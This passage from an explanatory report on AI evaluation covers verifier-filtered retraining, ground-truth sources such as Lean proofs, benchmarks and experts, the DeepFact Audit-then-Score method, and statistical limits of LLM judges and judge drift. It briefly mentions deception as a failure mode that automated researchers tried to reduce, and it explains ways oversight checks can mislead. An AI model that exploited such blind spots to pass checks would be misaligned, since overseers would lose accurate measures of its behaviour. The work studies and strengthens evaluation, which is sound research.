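Here D₀ is the average squared distance at the start, ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, p is the number of unknowns and σ² is the noise variance. The sum covers the rounds so far, and nⱼ is the number of accepted examples per unknown in round j. If ρ is 0.8, the first term falls to about 1% of its original size in ten rounds. The second term approaches zero over time if the number of accepted examples keeps growing.

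The generator therefore ends at θc, whatever the true value is. Without a verifier, the estimate doesn't move systematically in any direction. More synthetic data can then limit the random error, but it can't improve the estimate.

Accuracy improves early on because filtering removes some of the random error in the first estimate, though it also adds some of the verifier's bias. When real data is scarce, the random error is large, so even a somewhat biased verifier helps. As the rounds continue, the random error shrinks but the bias remains. If the bias is small, accuracy improves and then levels off or declines, but if it is large, the generator can end up worse than it started.

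Yi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image generation. They trained a generator on 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping only the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones; lower scores are better. The best generator scored 21.17, not far from the 17.56 scored by a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a verifier severely degraded the images.

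The improvement drew on more than the 500 images, because the verifier had trained on the full 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, results leveled off earlier or declined, as the theory predicts. Results also leveled off with the best verifier, which Yi and colleagues attribute partly to the small initial sample and partly to the verifier too often rejecting the harder kinds of image.

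In their other test, a small language model wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. After each of 15 rounds, a program kept the 12.5% of summaries whose words overlapped most with the reference summaries. Scores rose at first, then leveled off, while a model retrained without filtering barely changed. Because the program had the reference summaries, the test shows that filtering can pass on good information, but not what happens when a fallible person does the filtering. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a single true set of numbers, and that nothing comparable may exist for language.

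If a person is the verifier, θc stands for what that person believes. On a factual question, such as how many riders a new transit line will attract, repeated filtering would move the model toward the person's forecast, and past the truth if that forecast is too high. Checking more often or more strictly would only move the model to the forecast sooner. To correct the error, someone would have to improve the forecast, for instance by comparing it with ridership on similar existing lines.

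The theorem is more reassuring than the illustration with invisible errors, where the total kept growing, because Yi and colleagues assume the verifier has a belief about every unknown. In the long run, the error therefore can't exceed the verifier's own. A planner reviewing a 400-page transit plan may have no view on many of the details. They would accept any value for those details, so filtering wouldn't keep the model's errors about them from growing.

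On a question of values, the person's view defines the goal, so converging on that view may be the aim. But the theorem assumes that the view stays fixed. If the model's proposals change it, the model has no fixed point to converge on.

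## What counts as verified ground truth, and how much of it is needed

Checking a model against verified answers helps only if those answers are correct and come from somewhere other than the model. School records could supply such answers for the portraits. For harder tasks, the possible sources depend on unaided human judgment to different degrees, and those that depend on it least cover the fewest tasks.

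| Source, from least to most dependent on unaided judgment | Tasks it covers | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | Mathematics, and programs with an exact specification | Whether the formal statement matches what they meant |
| Program tests and automatic scoring | Code and other work that a program can score | What to test, and which results count as right |
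| Later real-world outcomes | Forecasts, and decisions with measurable effects | What to measure, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Adjudication by several experts | Questions that several qualified people can study | How to settle disagreements, and which questions to drop |
| One expert's opinion | Almost anything that someone understands | The answer itself |

### Machine-checked proofs

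A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. The proof first has to be translated into a form the program can read, which used to take years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 person-years for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. AI systems can now do the translation, and one from Anthropic produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

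In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign. But a paper can come with code even if Lean hasn't checked its main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and that OpenAI never said it did. For example, one paper is about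 Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

Even when the code states a main theorem, people have to check that it is the theorem they meant. Xena gives a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited a, b and c to numbers from 1 to 100, Lean would accept a valid proof, but the result wouldn't cover larger numbers.

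This check gets harder as theorems need more definitions. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence because leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But if the definition of a simple group were too narrow, the theorem could be true and still cover less than mathematicians intended.

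Proofs can settle very little about a transit plan. They could show that a timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time, but not that the timetable suits the city.

### Automatic tests and later outcomes

Automatic tests cover more tasks than proofs do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception, in small language models. The researchers used benchmarks to determine whether a method worked. The agents never saw the test questions, and for each kind of failure the researchers kept one benchmark entirely hidden. The agents' top methods improved results on all ten hidden benchmarks.

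People still had to choose the benchmarks, and their choice mattered because the improvement did not generalize when agents optimized a single benchmark. Some benchmarks also used a language model to grade answers, which brings back an imperfect judge.

Repeated testing is also a problem because, as Chen and colleagues note, the best of roughly 150 scores is likely to be too high. If 150 methods are equally good but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 5 points too high on average. Developers who have used a set of verified answers to choose a model therefore need a fresh set to measure how good it is. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen ones with a separate audit.

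Real-world outcomes can settle questions that no program can score. By 2041, a transit authority will know how many people rode its trains in 2040, and that count won't depend on the forecaster's opinion. But someone has to decide whether ridership is the right thing to measure, and nobody will observe the ridership of the design the city didn't build. New outcomes also arrive too late for re-checks during training. Developers can use old forecasts instead, as long as the model hasn't been exposed to the results.

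### Several experts or one

When neither a program nor an outcome can settle a question, developers have to rely on experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) pairs long solutions to hard questions with experts' notes on the errors. The experts also marked which items were unambiguous and ready to use. In the medical set, 222 of 319 items passed, and in the Lojban set, 120 of 192. For the sets with sentence-by-sentence labels, the researchers kept only sentences that a majority of experts had marked as either correct or flawed.

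Excluding unclear cases makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it leaves developers with no ground truth for the questions that divide experts. A high score on the remaining questions therefore doesn't show how well a model answers the disputed ones.

Often only one person has the right expertise. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such a person is by recruiting PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist checked three reports on questions from a field in which they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error, for instance by reversing cause and effect. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had checked against the cited source. The specialists knew that their full pay depended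 on passing hidden tests.

The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Of those claims, 120 were false, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Their score implies that the specialists accepted at least 33 of the false claims.

The researchers' remedy, Audit-then-Score, treats the specialists' answers as a first draft of the answer key. An AI agent checks the same claims and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the key. A specialist compares this evidence with the reasons for the existing answer and decides whether to change the key. The researchers score the agent only after these decisions. Over three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the key's accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%.

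Some of this gain may have come from looking at the claims again, but the specialists also improved on the agent's work. In the first round, the agent was right on 104 of the 143 hidden claims (73%), while the revised key was right on 80%. The specialists ended up with the right answer on 96 of the 104 claims the agent got right and 19 of the 39 it got wrong, for an informativeness of about 0.41. This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment in which freelancers did no better than GPT-4 alone. The specialists knew their fields and had formed their own opinions before seeing the agent's.

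Reviewing only some of the disputes slowed the improvement. In a simulation based on the recorded decisions, reviewing a random quarter of the disputes in each round brought the key to 76.2% after three rounds, and reviewing three quarters brought it to 89.5%. The number of claims that needed a specialist's attention fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round. Even so, building the full benchmark of 944 claims took over 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim.

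### Whether a revised answer key stays independent

In Audit-then-Score, the agent proposes changes to the answer key that researchers use to score the agent. A specialist decides on each change but reviews only the claims the agent disputes. If the agent's answer and the key contain the same mistake, nobody looks at that claim again until a later agent disputes it. In the first round, the specialists and the agent were both wrong on 16 of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of them.

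If each claim counts as either supported or unsupported, the reported proportions give a rough estimate of how this affects the agent's score. The agent was right on 73% of the hidden claims but agreed with the original key on only 56%, because the key had so many mistakes. It agreed with the revised key on 81%. The revised key was much more accurate, but it overstated the agent's accuracy because the agent had also made 20 of the key's 28 remaining mistakes.

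The hidden claims don't have this problem, since the researchers set those answers in advance. Results on these claims are good evidence that the key improved, although inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than errors AI systems make naturally. The other claims have no independent answer.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can adapt the key to the agents' style of reasoning. They plan to let AI agents do most of the later auditing, and to bring experts back for a new audit once changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts (at least 48 of the 944 claims). To make the key independent of the agents again, the experts would have to reexamine some claims that nobody had disputed, without seeing the agents' arguments first. Using one developer's model to revise the key and another's to take the test would help only partly, because models from different developers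 share many mistakes.

### How many checks a low failure rate requires

Suppose developers check n randomly chosen outputs against verified answers and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate were 1%, the probability of finding no failures in 300 checks would be 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be lower still. If the developers find none, they can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 checks without a failure. In general, when no check fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of checks. A single failure among 300 checks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

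The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every failure. If the reviewer notices only half of them, 300 clean checks show only that the failure rate is below 2%. If the reviewer can't recognize a certain kind of failure, no number of checks can rule it out.

Each result also applies only to the model that the developers checked, on the kind of task they sampled. Showing a failure rate below 1% after each of ten training rounds takes 3,000 checks in total, or 1,250 hours of expert work at 25 minutes per check, as in the DeepFact study. A limit of 0.1% would take ten times as long. Random checks are impractical for a disastrous failure that happens once in a million outputs, because ruling it out would take about three million checks.

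### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Developers can save expert time by having a cheaper judge, such as another AI model, assess most of the outputs. The judge's approval rate usually differs from the share of outputs that are correct, because the judge rejects some correct ones and approves some wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests, such as those used in medical screening:

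share correct = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge approves 80% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The formula gives 0.50 / 0.65, so about 77% of the answers are correct. Out of 100 answers, the judge would approve about 73 of the 77 correct ones and 7 of the 23 wrong ones, which matches the 80% approval rate.

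The denominator is the judge's informativeness. If it is zero, the approval rate is the same however many answers are correct, so no correction is possible.

A judge who is only slightly informative is almost as useless as one who is uninformative. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.10, the judge approves 90% of answers if all are wrong and 95% if all are right. An error of one percentage point in the measured approval rate therefore changes the estimated share of right answers by 20 points.

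Developers also have to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which takes true labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty, developers using the first judge would need about 290 labeled answers, half of them right and half wrong, to estimate the model's accuracy to within five points, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. With the slightly informative judge, they would need about 40,000.

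Without any judge, the developers could get the same precision by labeling about 270 randomly chosen answers. In this example, the first judge therefore saves labels only if the developers can reuse its sensitivity and specificity for other models.

The correction also can't remove mistakes in the labels themselves. Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth, so they estimate the share of answers that people would approve.

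### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Another way to combine a few true labels with many verdicts from a judge is to measure how far the judge's average verdict is from the average true label on the labeled answers, then adjust the judge's average on all the answers by that amount. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on this and similar methods in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, the best method at most halves the number of true labels needed, however many verdicts the judge gives.

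The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores, methods that are correct on average, and labeled answers chosen at random. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time. The number of labels can then fall by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model, which gives a factor of at most two.

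In practice, the saving can be much smaller. Suppose the model's answers and the judge's verdicts are each right 90% of the time. If half the judge's mistakes are approvals of wrong answers and half are rejections of right ones, ρ² is about 0.2, and a task that required 1,000 true labels now requires about 800. If all the judge's mistakes are rejections of right answers, it requires about 560. The developers also need true labels to measure how often the judge is wrong, and when the judge and the model are wrong equally often, this is about as hard as measuring the model directly.

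Using the judge's verdicts without a correction can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. Two models also get that 80% right. The first gets another 5% of the questions right and the second another 10%, so their true accuracies are 85% and 90%. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from its own, so it scores the first model at 95% and the second at 90%.

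Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on two benchmarks. When the judge gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The savings grew when the judge reported how likely each answer was to be right, and the factor also just exceeded two for one slightly weaker model. The models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models developers use.

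The theorem also applies to human judges, and Dorner and colleagues mention poorly instructed crowdworkers. A person who is less accurate than the model can therefore replace at most half of the verified answers needed to measure it. So it matters whether evaluation is easier than production, as Leike and colleagues assume. A judge who makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of verified answers needed by at most a factor of four, and one who makes a tenth as many can reduce it by at most a factor of 20. Developers may need only a few verified answers for work that people can check mechanically. If the work is a ridership forecast that the reviewer couldn't have improved on, they need nearly as many as they would without the reviewer.

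### How soon a trained judge goes out of date

Measurements of a judge's reliability may stop being accurate when the model being judged changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. Most of the detailed results come from olympiad-style math problems. The answers came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%.

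The researchers trained each of three judges in three ways on the older models' answers. All nine versions were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training the judges on the newer answers instead of the older ones improved their accuracy on the newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The newer answers don't seem to be inherently harder to judge, since eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did better on them than on older ones. The drop probably occurred because the first judges had to assess answers that differed from those they had learned from.

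Updating a judge can take less training than replacing it. Using one of the training methods, Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on older answers and trained them further on newer ones, with roughly a third as many steps as a full training run. Two of the three then did about as well on newer answers as judges trained on newer answers from scratch.

Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, even when the answers came from the same models as before. In iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, the questions and the models change together, so a judge may lose accuracy for both reasons in every round.

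Outdated measurements also distort the correction for an imperfect judge. Suppose a model is right 77% of the time, and the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50 since the developers last measured it. The judge now approves about 85% of the answers. If the developers correct for the judge's errors using the old specificity, they will estimate the model's accuracy at 84% and mistake the judge's decline for an improvement in the model.

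The study compares only two groups of models, so it can't show how quickly a judge gets worse or how often to re-check it. It does suggest re-checking when the model changes substantially rather than on a fixed schedule. After each substantial round of training, developers could label a fresh sample of the model's outputs and measure the judge again before relying on its verdicts. The same precaution makes sense for a human judge. A planner who caught 70% of the bad forecasts from last year's model may catch fewer from this year's if the new model no longer makes the arithmetic mistakes that used to reveal them.
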